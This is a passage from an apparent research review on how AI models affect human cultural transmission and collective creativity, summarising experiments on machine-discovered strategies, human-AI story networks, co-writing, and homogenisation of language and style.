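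Many participants did understand what they had learned. In the later generations of the mixed populations, the share who described the strategy of accepting losses rose from 2.7 per cent before watching a teacher to 39.8 per cent afterwards. One participant advised taking a loss on the first three moves and then alternating between two high-scoring points. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so the strategy spread entirely through demonstrations.

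### Three conditions for lasting influence

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can change human culture for good if it meets three conditions:

- People rarely discover it themselves. Otherwise, the machine adds little.
- People can learn it and pass it on.
- People can see that it works better, so they choose to learn from those who use it.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together, as ten rounds of pilot tests showed. In the first round, participants couldn't repeat the strategy even after seeing it, and when Brinkmann and colleagues added a written explanation, four out of ten managed it. A simpler puzzle let most people learn the strategy, but some then found it without help. The researchers prevented this by hiding the unexplored parts of the network, so that players couldn't work backwards from the largest gains. By the last pilot, they had also removed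 about 9 per cent of the networks, those on which avoiding losses gave a better result, because these confused learners. In that pilot, nine out of 20 people imitated the strategy without error.

The experiment therefore shows that a discovery can last when the researchers arrange all three conditions. It doesn't show how often the conditions occur together elsewhere, and the evidence on what happens when only one is missing comes from simulations. In the 2025 version, machine discoveries almost completely disappeared when simulated learners picked their teachers at random. In the simulations published in 2026, which ran for 20 generations, the better strategy also failed to last when learners paid too little attention to differences in score or when the scores were very noisy.

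A rough calculation shows why the choice of teacher matters. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people who watch the strategy learn it, and that anyone who uses it scores higher than anyone who doesn't. The table gives the average number of users in the next generation of eight.

| Users among eight players | Next generation, teacher picked at random | Next generation, best of five candidates |
|---|---|---|
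| 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With random teachers, the number of users falls by 60 per cent per generation and the strategy soon dies out. When learners pick the best of five candidate teachers, a single user can teach most of the next generation, which makes up for the many learners who fail. In the experiment, 86.7 per cent of participants chose the candidate with the highest score. The populations in the experiment lost the strategy more often than expected from these numbers, perhaps because some users carried it out too poorly to stand out.

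### Why the two experiments ended differently

In both experiments, the machine's approach required people to accept losses that they would normally avoid, but almost everything else about the learning differed.

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What people could copy | A route through the same network | A rule for new networks |
| Choice of teacher | None, only the previous player | One of five, with scores shown |
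| Machine players | One, in second position | Three, in the first generation |
| Learning from the teacher | One viewing of one route | Watching, repeating and trying on four networks |
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Higher than almost any person's |

The task made the later strategy easier to preserve. "Take the losses first" is short enough to remember and worked on every network, whereas a route of eight moves was useful on only one. Players in 2022 could copy a good route without understanding it, but if they changed a few moves, they might lose the gain that justified an early loss. The next player would then see a poor score and have little reason to copy the rest.

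Selection also changed between the two experiments. The 2022 players saw the previous player's score, but they could use it only to decide how closely to follow that one player. If that player had abandoned the algorithm's solution, the chain lost it. In 2026, a strategy could survive even if seven of eight players failed, as long as the eighth succeeded and later learners saw that player's score. *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's description of the group's projects, presents such selective learning as the question behind the follow-up.

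Feedback also helped the later participants overcome their dislike of losses. They gained 100 points for each move they repeated correctly and lost 100 for each mistake. Four times, they then tried the same network themselves and could compare their result with the teacher's. The 2022 players could also compare their score with the previous player's, but they never returned to a network to try the other approach.

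Because these differences occurred together, the two experiments can't show which mattered most. The simulations suggest that selection did, but they assume rather than measure how well people learn. Repeating the 2026 experiment with one randomly assigned teacher per learner, and everything else the same, would test the effect of choice directly.

As a check on convergence, people played opposite roles in the two experiments. In the 2022 experiment, they returned the chain to their own habits and removed what made the algorithm different. In the 2026 experiment, they spread the machine's strategy. This briefly increased the variety between populations, because nine of the mixed populations had someone using the strategy at the end and six didn't. Of the 15 human-only populations, 14 had never found it. If people had copied perfectly, though, all the mixed populations would have ended up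 with the same machine-made strategy.

### When no score shows which answer is better

Neither experiment tested moral judgment, so applying their results to it is an inference. A machine could well produce a moral argument that few people would think of and many could repeat. The third condition is usually missing, because people who disagree about an argument also tend to disagree about what would make it better. The simulations suggest that an unfamiliar argument would then fade and people would return to what they found natural before. In the 2022 experiment, the machine's solutions faded even though everyone could see their scores.

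An argument that suits people's existing tastes could be passed down without a score. If readers find quarrels unpleasant, they may repeat a model's advice about "clear communication" and leave out the tenant's accusation against the landlord, as the model did.

People also rarely choose whom to learn from at random. Without a score, they can follow whoever is popular or confident, or whoever already agrees with them. The arguments that do best by those standards would then survive, whether or not they are good. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning approval ratings to moral arguments. If highly rated arguments lasted longer regardless of their content, the ratings would be guiding selection as the score did in the puzzles.

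Even an accurate score can measure the wrong thing. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that people may have left some strategies unexplored for ethical reasons. If the three losses of 50 points in their puzzle fell on another player, the winning strategy would appear to score even higher, and learners who looked only at scores would have more reason to adopt it. Similarly, if tenants copied whichever letters recovered the most money, a misleading letter could spread because it worked.

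Theoretical models of culture often avoid this difficulty by assuming that everything has a known value. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) simulates people who copy either their most successful neighbour or the best option an algorithm can find. A combination of the two gives the highest payoffs, but the algorithm is given the payoff of every option in advance. For a moral position, somebody would first have to decide what counts as a payoff, and that may be the thing in dispute. Some parts of a moral argument can be checked. For example, records can show whether a policy reduced evictions, and people could learn from whoever predicted that correctly while still disagreeing about whether the policy was fair.

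The experiments also let a machine contribute only once, near the start of a chain, whereas people outside the laboratory can consult a model at every step. When they do, the model's influence doesn't depend on people preserving what it contributed. Even if they forgot each suggestion within two retellings, as the 2022 players did, the next suggestion would still move the text in the same direction.

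## People and models writing stories together

Models can contribute throughout a story they write with people, not only near the start as in the puzzle experiments. Some of these mixed groups have produced more varied stories than models alone, but the experiments suggest different reasons. In one, people seemed to keep the story they received while the model invented new material. In another, people threw out parts of the story and the model kept them.

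Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that much of the dispute about AI and creativity comes from treating novelty and diversity as the same thing. Novelty is how far a single work departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. Suppose ten writers each rewrite a story about a lost key, and all ten move it to a space station. Each version is novel compared with the usual lost-key story, but the ten together have little diversity. A model that gives everyone the same surprising idea can therefore raise novelty and lower diversity, as often happens when people write with a model's help. Creativity ratings can't reveal the loss of diversity, because raters judge each story separately.

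### Stories on a grid

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) built networks arranged in a 5×5 grid. Every network started from the same story, in which John can't find his front-door key, panics, and then hears it jingling inside the house, where his cat has been playing with it. In each of 25 iterations, a new participant at every position saw the neighbours' stories, selected one and rewrote it for participants in the next iteration. People and models had the same instruction, to elaborate creatively on the story and add their own details and ideas. Each person contributed once and was not told that a model might have written some of the stories.

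One network contained only people, one only copies of GPT-4o, and one a mixture. Shiiku and colleagues describe the mixture as half and half, but by their totals people wrote about 41 per cent of its stories. They made 996 calls to GPT-4o, of which 625 went to the model-only network, leaving 371 for the mixed network, alongside 254 people. Each condition also seems to have had a single network, since 25 positions over 25 iterations make 625 stories.

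About 100 other people rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. To measure diversity, Shiiku and colleagues compared the words in the stories, giving most weight to words that were common in one story but rare in the others. A set of stories scores close to 1 if the average pair shares few distinctive words. They calculated this score for each block of five iterations.

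| Network | Average creativity | Change in creativity | Average diversity | Change in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | −0.13 | 0.823 | – |
| GPT-4o only | 3.57 | +0.46 | 0.880 | −0.034 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | +0.26 | 0.860 | +0.098 |

The GPT-4o network began with the most diverse stories, but the mixed network had the most diverse stories by the end. If both changed at a steady rate, diversity fell from about 0.90 to 0.86 in the GPT-4o network and rose from about 0.81 to 0.91 in the mixed network. Averaged over the whole run, the GPT-4o network's stories were still slightly more diverse, and raters found them by far the most creative.

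If people and GPT-4o had each kept the ratings they earned on their own, the mixed network's creativity score would have averaged about 3.1, but it averaged 2.33, slightly below the score for people alone. Either GPT-4o wrote much worse stories in the mixed network, or the score mainly covers the people's stories. The lower end of the score's confidence interval implies about 250 ratings, which is close to the number of people in that network. If the diversity score covers the same stories, it measures how varied the people's writing became rather than the variety of the whole network.

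Each diversity score is based on stories from one connected network, so it measures only diversity within a group. With a single mixed network, nobody can tell whether a second one would have produced the same range of stories.

### Who preserves and who invents

Shiiku and colleagues attribute the mixed network's rise to people preserving continuity while the model adds novelty. They base this on tracking words in the stories. In the people-only network, "John", "cat" and "keys" lasted until the end. GPT-4o dropped the original characters and objects and moved toward its own themes. Words such as "dreams", "danced" and "celestial" appeared and persisted only when the model worked alone.

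This combination could produce variety. Suppose that GPT-4o adds a lighthouse to one copy of the story and a talking violin to another. If GPT-4o also writes the next versions, it may drop both and return to dreams and stars. If people write them, the lighthouse and the violin survive, and the two stories can develop separately. The model's additions are also necessary, because if people only preserved what they received, all 25 stories would still be about John and his cat.

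The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, though, because it comes mostly from comparing the two unmixed networks. In the mixed network, the words of the original story did not last to the end, so if people preserved anything there, it was not original details such as John's keys. A map of the stories' meanings placed the mixed network's stories between those of the other two networks, which suggests that people took up some of the model's material. An experimenter could test the mechanism directly by measuring how much of each story people and GPT-4o each kept when rewriting it in the mixed network.

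A mixed network could also have high diversity simply because it contains two kinds of story. In the unmixed networks, the average similarity between two stories was about 0.18 for people and 0.12 for GPT-4o. If the similarity between a person's story and a model's story were only 0.05 (an invented figure), a pool with 41 per cent of its stories from people would have a diversity of about 0.90, higher than either source alone, even if the people and the model had never read each other's work. Comparing the mixed network with such a pool would show what the interaction added. However, pooling doesn't explain why the mixed network's diversity started as low as the people-only network's.

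A larger follow-up answers part of this objection. In *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Shiiku's group ran networks with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. The mixed networks combined the highest diversity across iterations with high creativity, a more favourable result than the first experiment's. People also wrote much more varied stories in mixed networks than among other people, which pooling cannot produce. People seem to have influenced AI agents too, since Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues report in *Collective Creativity in Human–AI Hybrid Societies* that AI agents kept more of their diversity when they interacted with people.

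The follow-up also combined GPT and Claude in one network and found part of the same benefit. This is one of the more encouraging results for mixing models without people. In the three-model conversations of Kong and colleagues, by contrast, mixing brought no measurable gain. Those conversations had no task, whereas each agent in the story networks received a specific text and an instruction to add to it.

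### Guessing a hidden word

The pattern of people preserving and models inventing did not hold in another creative task, described in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, by Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026). Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass" or "metamorphosis". After each guess, they saw a score based on how similarly the guess and the hidden word are used in a large body of text. Each player had ten guesses, and the best guess and its score then went to the next player, for ten rounds in all. The researchers ran 200 games for each kind of group. In the mixed games, the player in each round was randomly either a person or a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

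Li and colleagues measured lexical diversity as the share of distinct words among a game's 100 guesses. A person who played all ten rounds alone scored 0.86, mixed groups scored 0.58, and groups of Gemini scored 0.37. People taking turns also used more distinct words than the mixed groups did. The mixed groups therefore fell between people and models, whereas with stories they overtook both.

| Group | Lexical diversity | Average best score per round |
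|---|---|---|
| People and Gemini | 0.58 | 87.8 |
| Gemini and GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 72.8 |
| Gemini only | 0.37 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.1 only | 0.29 | 64.1 |

Variety has a different value in this game because the players are trying to find a hidden word. Groups that come close to the word should narrow their search, and both the all-human and the mixed groups did this over the rounds. The Gemini groups also narrowed their search, but without coming close. When the hidden word was "compass", for example, they kept to musical instruments. The mixed groups scored best, ahead of people taking turns.

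Here the models stayed closer than people did to the guesses they inherited. Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify the strategy used in each round. People tended to try something different when the inherited guess had scored poorly and to search nearby when it had scored well. Gemini on its own searched nearby in 99 per cent of rounds, whatever the score.

The mixed groups did better because people moved the search to a better area and Gemini searched that area efficiently. Gemini scored much better with people than with its own copies. People scored about the same in mixed groups as in all-human ones, so the mixed groups' higher average must have come from Gemini's rounds.

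### One human role in a chain of models

Adding people to a group also raises a practical question about which part of the work they should do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into six stages:

1. Plan a story from a short writing prompt.
2. Write a draft from the plan.
3. Review the draft.
4. Revise it.
5. Review the revision.
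6. Revise it again.

A different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage, working only from the prompt and the material passed on to it. Some chains contained only people, some contained only models, and in the rest people took one role and models took the others. These mixed chains included one person if the human role was planning or writing, and two if it was reviewing or revising. Li and colleagues used four prompts and aimed for 24 chains of each kind. After they removed contributions that people had apparently copied or generated with AI, 427 story versions by 333 people and the model remained.

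Four readers rated each story's creativity on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure diversity, the researchers compared each story's embedding with those of stories that other chains of the same kind wrote from the same prompt. This measures diversity between chains, which the grid experiment did not. In the table, the figures for mixed chains are for the final version of the story, while those for unmixed chains appear to average all three versions.

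| Chain | Creativity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 4.35 | 0.53 |
| Models only | 5.10 | 0.19 |
| A person plans | between 4.54 and 5.33 | 0.36 |
| A person writes | between 4.54 and 5.33 | 0.28 |
| People review | 5.33 | 0.21 |
| People revise | 4.54 | 0.40 |

(The paper's text at one point attaches the 0.40 to reviewing, but its other results show that it belongs to revising.)

Stories were more diverse when people took part in planning, writing or revising them than when models worked alone, but they were still less diverse than stories written by people alone. Having people review the models' work made no detectable difference at any stage. Li and colleagues observe that the models seldom acted on people's comments.

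They recommend planning as the best human role because it combined high diversity with creativity close to that of models alone. They also say that human revision raises diversity but lowers creativity. The evidence is strong on diversity but weaker on creativity. After correction for multiple comparisons, no mixed chain differed significantly from the model-only chains in creativity, and the four roles did not differ significantly from one another. With about 24 chains of each kind, a moderate loss of creativity from planning could have gone unnoticed, and the apparent loss from revising could be chance.

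The best role also depends on how much one values diversity. Li and colleagues put both measures on a common scale and varied their relative weight. Reviewing scored highest when diversity counted for less than about 20 per cent, planning when it counted for 20 to 50 per cent, and revising above that. Writing never scored highest, although people enjoyed it more than reviewing.

### What survives the model's revisions

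The first drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had planned them or written them. Judging from the published averages, after two rounds of revision by a model, the stories people had planned kept about three-quarters of their extra diversity over model-only stories, while those people had written kept a little over two-fifths.

A likely reason is that GPT-4 Turbo changed wording more readily than plot. Li and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.6, classify the changes to characters, events and causal links in the unmixed chains. New elements accounted for 51 per cent of the changes in people's chains and 37 per cent in the models'. People also removed elements (14 per cent) or changed an element's identity or function (8 per cent). The models mostly reworded existing elements (44 per cent) or added detail to them (10 per cent).

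A person who plans a science-fiction story decides who is in it and what happens, and the models largely keep those decisions. Someone writing from a model's plan has less control over the plot and contributes more through wording, which later models replace. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers classified operations only in the unmixed chains, so they did not trace human plans and drafts through the models' revisions in the same way.

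The plots of the model-only chains varied little. In two chains given the same prompt, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter, and the stories differ mainly in his background. People given that prompt wrote about an AI awakening happily and about scientists who feared it would awaken.

Some of the variety in people's stories came from writers ignoring the task. One draft for the same prompt was about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next reviser reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first experience of consciousness, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Such corrections make stories both better and more alike. Between the draft and the final version, diversity fell by 0.11 in the people-only chains and rose by 0.02 in the model-only chains. Li and colleagues attribute the rise largely to rewording.

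In a moral argument, the claim and the reasons for it would correspond to a story's plan. A tenant might write down that the landlord kept the deposit out of spite, that the flat was clean and that the neighbours saw the photographs, then have a model write the prose. If models preserve the elements of arguments as GPT-4 Turbo preserved plots, the accusation would be more likely to survive in a plan than in a finished letter that models revise. No one has tested this with moral texts, and the telephone games with news articles and complaints suggest that models can drop these elements too. Unlike an accusation, a story's events also contain nothing inherently offensive for a model to soften.

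### Why the two story experiments disagree

Li and colleagues present their comparison of unmixed groups as consistent with the grid experiment by Shiiku and colleagues. The creativity results agree, since readers preferred the models' stories in both studies. But people had the lowest diversity on the grid and the highest in the writing chains.

The stories' starting points are part of the explanation. On the grid, everyone inherited John, his key and his cat, so a person who kept them wrote a story that resembled the others. The writing chains began with a prompt that left the characters and most of the plot open, so each planner could invent something different. The same tendency to preserve a predecessor's choices would then keep the stories in separate chains different from one another.

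The measures also differed. The grid experiment compared distinctive words, so GPT-4o could score well by telling similar stories in different words. The embeddings in the writing chains are meant to capture meaning, but they also reflect wording. Applying both measures to both sets of stories would show how much of the reversal comes from the choice of measure.

It would still leave the difference in behaviour, with GPT-4o discarding characters and GPT-4 Turbo preserving them. The instructions are a plausible cause. GPT-4o had a complete anecdote to elaborate on, while GPT-4 Turbo, when revising, had a review to respond to and a 300-word limit. Perez and colleagues likewise found that changing an instruction changed both where a model moved a text and how strongly. "Preserver" and "inventor" may therefore describe how a participant behaves in a particular task. A group that benefits from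 having both could lose that benefit if the task changed.

### Priors, noise or selection

People could increase diversity by having different priors from the model's, by adding random variation, or by choosing which versions to pass on. The experiments provide some evidence on all three.

Random variation alone does not seem to be enough. In the word-guessing game, Li and colleagues tried Gemini at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.1. Higher temperatures modestly increased the number of different words but did not improve the scores. In the writing chains, they raised GPT-4 Turbo's temperature from 0.5 to 1 and used a new random seed for each call. The stories were more diverse than those from the original model-only chains but still less diverse than people's.

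Small amounts of noise can still help. Youngblood and colleagues describe a coordination game in which each player had to choose a colour different from those of all neighbours. Bots that occasionally chose at random helped groups of people escape dead ends, but only if the bots were central in the network and not too noisy. Any move that breaks a deadlock is useful in that game, whereas a random change to a story usually has to make sense as well.

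Different priors explain more of the gain from mixing. Combining Gemini and GPT-5.1 raised the average score by about 8 points over Gemini alone, a third of the gain from combining Gemini and people. The two models together used no more distinct words than Gemini alone, so the improvement came from where they searched rather than from a larger number of ideas.

People also differ from one another, which matters for diversity between chains. The 24 chains with human planners each had a different planner, but the model-only chains all used the same model. Switching every chain to another model would change the prior, but the chains would still share it. To imitate the variety among the human planners, an experimenter would have to give each chain a different model.

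Li and colleagues tried a simpler substitute, giving each copy of GPT-4 Turbo a different persona. This also increased diversity, but not to the human level. Personas may work better as a source of initial ideas. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect* (2026), ten personas produced 300 plots, and people who could draw on them wrote stories about as diverse as those by people who were given no plots.

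The evidence for selection is the weakest. On the grid, participants chose which neighbour's story to rewrite, but Shiiku and colleagues did not vary this choice separately from the rewriting. In the word game, the best-scoring guess was always selected, whoever had made it, so selection was the same in every group. People's plans and revisions increased diversity even in the writing chains, which offered no choice between stories, so selection is not necessary for the effect.

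Human reviewers, who judged the stories but had no control over the text, also achieved little. They could not reject a story or choose between two versions, so reviewing isn't quite selection. Youngblood and colleagues report a closer test of selection in chains of people and models that wrote computer code. Results were no worse when an AI replaced the human selector, provided that a person still wrote the instructions.

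Selection by people can reduce variety. On Artbreeder, a website for remixing AI-generated images, users preferred to build on simpler and less novel images, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. Across 130,882 lines of descent, the images drifted toward recurring themes. If participants on a grid also favoured familiar stories, their choices would tend to reduce the variety that their rewriting added.

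None of these experiments fully separates a person's prior from their noise. An experiment could do so by having each person revise several unrelated stories. If someone made them all darker or moved them all into the family home, that would be a prior. If the changes had nothing in common, much of the human contribution would be noise that raising a model's temperature does not reproduce.

### How long the gains last

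In the word-guessing game, mixed groups did better than groups made up only of people in the early and middle rounds, but the people-only groups improved sharply around rounds seven and eight and had caught up by rounds nine and ten. The mixed groups found good guesses sooner, which is useful if a search has to stop early. Their advantage over models alone was larger and lasted to the end of the game.

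The grid experiment ran longer, for 25 iterations, which is enough for a story to spread through the whole network. If stories pass only between positions that share a side, a story needs at most eight iterations to travel from one corner to the opposite one. But the mixed network's diversity rose over the run, so the network may not have settled by the time Shiiku and colleagues stopped. If people mostly preserve the stories they receive, the weighting formula implies that they only delay the drift toward the themes GPT-4o tends to produce. The mixed network could then be the most diverse after 25 iterations because it is still drifting, and could lose that lead later.

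The writing chains are too short to answer the question, with only two revisions after the draft. A rough projection of what could happen assumes that every further pair of model revisions preserves the same share of the human contribution as the first pair did.

| Model revisions after the draft | Extra diversity left from a human plan | Extra diversity left from a human draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 42% |
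| 4 | 56% | 18% |
| 10 | 24% | 1% |

The loss might also stop once the models had replaced all the wording they were inclined to replace, and then a human plot could last much longer than you would expect from the table. Ten or twenty more revisions would show whether the loss stops, and they would cost very little because models make them.

People who revise avoid this loss only because the chain ends with them. If a model took over afterwards, it would presumably begin to smooth out their changes too. On the grid, new people joined in every iteration, so the experiment did not test whether the mixed network's diversity would last without them. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, an earlier version of the study by Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), notes that people outside the laboratory meet repeatedly and can change whom they interact with, whereas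 each participant on the grid wrote once from a fixed position. People who have read several of the model's stories may write more like the model the next time, and an experiment that keeps bringing in new participants would not show that effect.

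## People who write with the help of a model

People can counter a model's habits only if their contributions are their own. The mixed story networks became more varied with people in them, but someone who drafts with a chatbot may mostly pass on the chatbot's habits. Adding that person to a chain would then be much like adding another copy of the model.

How much of a text remains the person's own depends on how the two divide the work. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked online participants for two kinds of short text. One was a creative scientific hypothesis, for example about why the stars are disappearing from the sky one by one. The other was a story of three to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Besides people working alone, the researchers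 compared five forms of co-creation:

- The person copies the model's answer. (The researchers simulated this by taking answers straight from the model.)
- The model writes a draft and the person edits it.
- The person writes a draft and the model edits it.
- The person supplies ideas and the model writes the answer. The person can revise the ideas and ask for a new draft.
- The model supplies ideas and the person writes the answer. The person can ask for more ideas.

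The study collected about 50 answers for each form on each of eight tasks. When everyone used the same Qwen model, copying its answers produced the highest quality and the least diversity. People who wrote from the model's ideas produced more varied hypotheses than people working alone, and only slightly less varied stories. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote the text, diversity was lower for both hypotheses and stories.

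Models replace much of the wording they receive, which may be why it matters so much who writes last. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) scores revisions of argumentative essays by how much the wording changed, with 0 meaning the same words at the same frequencies. People's revisions of their own essays mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's revisions averaged 0.476.

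### Giving people different models

Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving participants a mixture of ten models, each with a randomly chosen persona. The single model, GPT-5.4, was not in the mixture. In a separate test on two of the hypothesis tasks, three people grouped answers that expressed the same idea, without knowing where the answers came from.

| Source of the answers | Groups among 20 answers | Diversity score (people alone = 1) |
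|---|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 | 1.00 |
| Copied from one model | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| Copied from the mixture | 7.2 | 0.95 |
| People using one model's ideas | 7.7 | 0.98 |
| People using the mixture's ideas | 8.5 | 1.05 |

The mixture made copied answers almost as varied as people's own. Some of this gain came from the personas. For hypotheses in the main experiment, which used five models, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that personas raised the diversity of copied answers by 0.24 on the same scale and that using several models added another 0.20. The extra models added 0.12 when models edited people's drafts, but when people wrote the final answer, diversity fell by about 0.03. For stories, the extra models added between 0.05 and 0.15 in every form of co-creation. These estimates are rough because only about a fifth of the mixture's answers came from the Qwen model that served as the comparison.

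In the mixture, different people used different models, whereas the telephone games passed one text through several models. Varied first drafts can keep people's texts different from one another even if alternating models within a chain does not.

### How diversity falls as more people use a model

Let x be the share of people who use the model. If we pick two texts at random, both come from unaided writers with probability (1 − x)², both from model users with probability x², and one from each with probability 2x(1 − x). The diversity of the whole collection is therefore

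(1 − x)² × H + x² × C + 2x(1 − x) × D

where H is the average difference between two unaided texts, C the average difference between two co-written texts, and D the average difference between an unaided text and a co-written one. As an illustration, take H = 1, C = 0.33 and D = 1, which roughly match the results for answers copied from GPT-5.4.

| Share of people copying the model | Diversity |
|---|---|
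| 0% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.33 |

Diversity falls by 0.17 as the first half of the population adopts the model, and by another 0.50 as the second half does. A survey taken early in the spread of a model could therefore show almost no loss. If D is larger than both H and C, diversity peaks at partial adoption, as in the earlier example of pooling people's stories with GPT-4o's. Several of the mixture's curves peaked this way.

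To predict the diversity of an untested arrangement, Nguyen and colleagues fitted this relation:

diversity = H + bλ(M − H)x + cλ²(H + A − 2M)x²

A is the average difference between two of the model's own texts, and M is the average difference between a model's text and an unaided person's. The model's influence, λ, is 0 if co-written texts resemble people's unaided work and 1 if they resemble the model's. The researchers estimated b and c from nine of the ten arrangements and predicted the tenth, repeating this for each arrangement in turn. They don't report the fitted values, but if co-written texts were a simple mixture of human-like and model-like ones, b would be 2 and c would be 1. In that case only the product λx matters, so a model that everyone uses lightly can reduce variety as much as one that a few people copy outright.

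The average error was 0.016, compared with 0.031 for a curve based only on the level of adoption. This is a good fit, but all the predictions were for tasks already in the data, and the value of λ came from the same form of co-creation with a different choice of models.

The adoption levels were also artificial, since the researchers created them by combining answers from separate groups. To check this method, they let 150 new participants choose whether to accept help. Half accepted a finished answer, 53 per cent accepted a draft and 67 per cent accepted ideas. In all three cases, diversity was within 0.03 of the value from the combined groups. But participants never read one another's answers, so the experiment covers a single round of writing and does not show what happens when people repeatedly learn from a model.

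### Three ways to share a model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse the repeated case mathematically. They describe a writer's style by how often the writer uses each of a set of features, such as certain words or sentence patterns. In every round, each writer moves part of the way toward this target:

(1 − k) × preferred style + k × the model's current style

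Here k is the pressure to conform. The preferred style belongs to the writer and never changes. The outcome depends on which kind of model people use:

- With a fixed model that everyone shares, each writer settles at the target for that model. If k is the same for everyone, a share 1 − k of the original difference between any two writers remains.
- With a shared model that developers retrain on its users' writing, the model moves to the average of the users' preferred styles, if k is again the same for everyone. The original model's style disappears, but the remaining difference between writers is still 1 − k.
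- With personalised models, each model learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. If a share ρ of the new training text comes from its own user, the difference that remains is (1 − k)/(1 − ρk).

Suppose that one writer prefers to phrase 90 per cent of criticisms bluntly and another prefers 50 per cent, while the model starts at 10 per cent. With k = 0.6, they end up here:

| Kind of model | Model's blunt criticisms | Writers' blunt criticisms | Gap between writers |
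|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, shared | 10% | 42% and 26% | 16 points |
| Retrained, shared | 70% | 78% and 62% | 16 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 0.5 | 76% and 64% | 81% and 59% | 23 points |
| Personalised, ρ = 1 | 90% and 50% | 90% and 50% | 40 points |

Retraining makes both writers much blunter than the fixed model does, but it leaves them just as similar to each other as the fixed model does. Only personalisation preserves more of the difference between them.

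Retraining a shared model can also reduce diversity when people conform to different degrees. In simulations with 100 writers, the retrained model left less diversity than the fixed one. A fixed model draws strong conformists toward its own style, which may be far from everyone else's, while a retrained model draws them to the middle of the group. Greater personalisation raised final diversity from about 0.057 with no personal feedback to 0.171 with only personal feedback, close to the starting level of 0.175. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the simulation settings for illustration and did not estimate them from real writers.

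The paper also models why people would conform. It assumes that a writer gains from sounding familiar, loses something by abandoning a preferred style, and gains from standing out. But a person who conforms also makes other people's styles less distinctive. If familiarity, preferred style and distinctiveness have weights of 3, 1 and 1, each writer moves 67% of the way toward the language model's style (k = 0.67), although 50% would be best for the group and would leave 2.25 times as much diversity, measured by squared distances. This calculation assumes that writers differ from the language model in unrelated ways. If two writers share quirks, one may stand out more when the other conforms.

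The most doubtful assumption is that preferred styles never change. If people gradually came to prefer the way they had been writing, the gap would keep shrinking with either shared model and with partial personalisation. Only a model that learned solely from its own user would preserve it.

### Words that people keep using

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment which suggests that people absorb a model's wording. In a picture-guessing game, 496 participants chatted with a model that always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the model. They used the model's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. The researchers assigned the synonyms randomly,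 so people's existing preferences can't explain the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything unusual about the model's vocabulary. The test came minutes after the chat, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

A later version of the work covers a longer period, using 824,634 podcast episodes published up to April 2026. Yakura and colleagues kept only conversations that seemed unscripted, and compared words that ChatGPT favours with a mix of other words whose frequencies had previously changed in the same way. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above the expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

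*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, but cautioned that models may have amplified an existing trend. Yakura and colleagues tested for earlier trends by moving ChatGPT's assumed release date back, and found no comparable acceleration in periods that ended before its actual release.

These results concern words, and opinions may not spread in the same way. Saying "mug" is easy, whereas changing one's mind about assisted dying might mean giving up other beliefs or disagreeing with friends. A similar experiment could have the model use "assisted suicide" with some participants and "medical aid in dying" with others, then measure the participants' words and views a week later. If only the words changed, people would be using more similar language, but their opinions would be no closer than before.

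### Resisting the model's style

The podcasts also contain evidence against steady convergence. The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15 per cent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. But newer GPT models also use "delve" less than people do, so speakers may still have been following the models. Words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected levels.

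In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), giving students access to AI raised the share of essay text that a detector classified as machine-written by 22 percentage points, from 6.6 per cent, but did not make their essays more similar. In a later session without AI, the traces of machine writing disappeared and similarity remained unchanged. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in which homogenisation persisted after people lost access to AI.

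The student result may partly reflect limited use of the model. If about 29 per cent of the texts in the adoption example came from a model, diversity would fall by only 5 or 6 per cent, which could be easy to miss in an experiment. A detector is also unlikely to pick up a few borrowed words in an otherwise human essay.

### Machine-written answers from human participants

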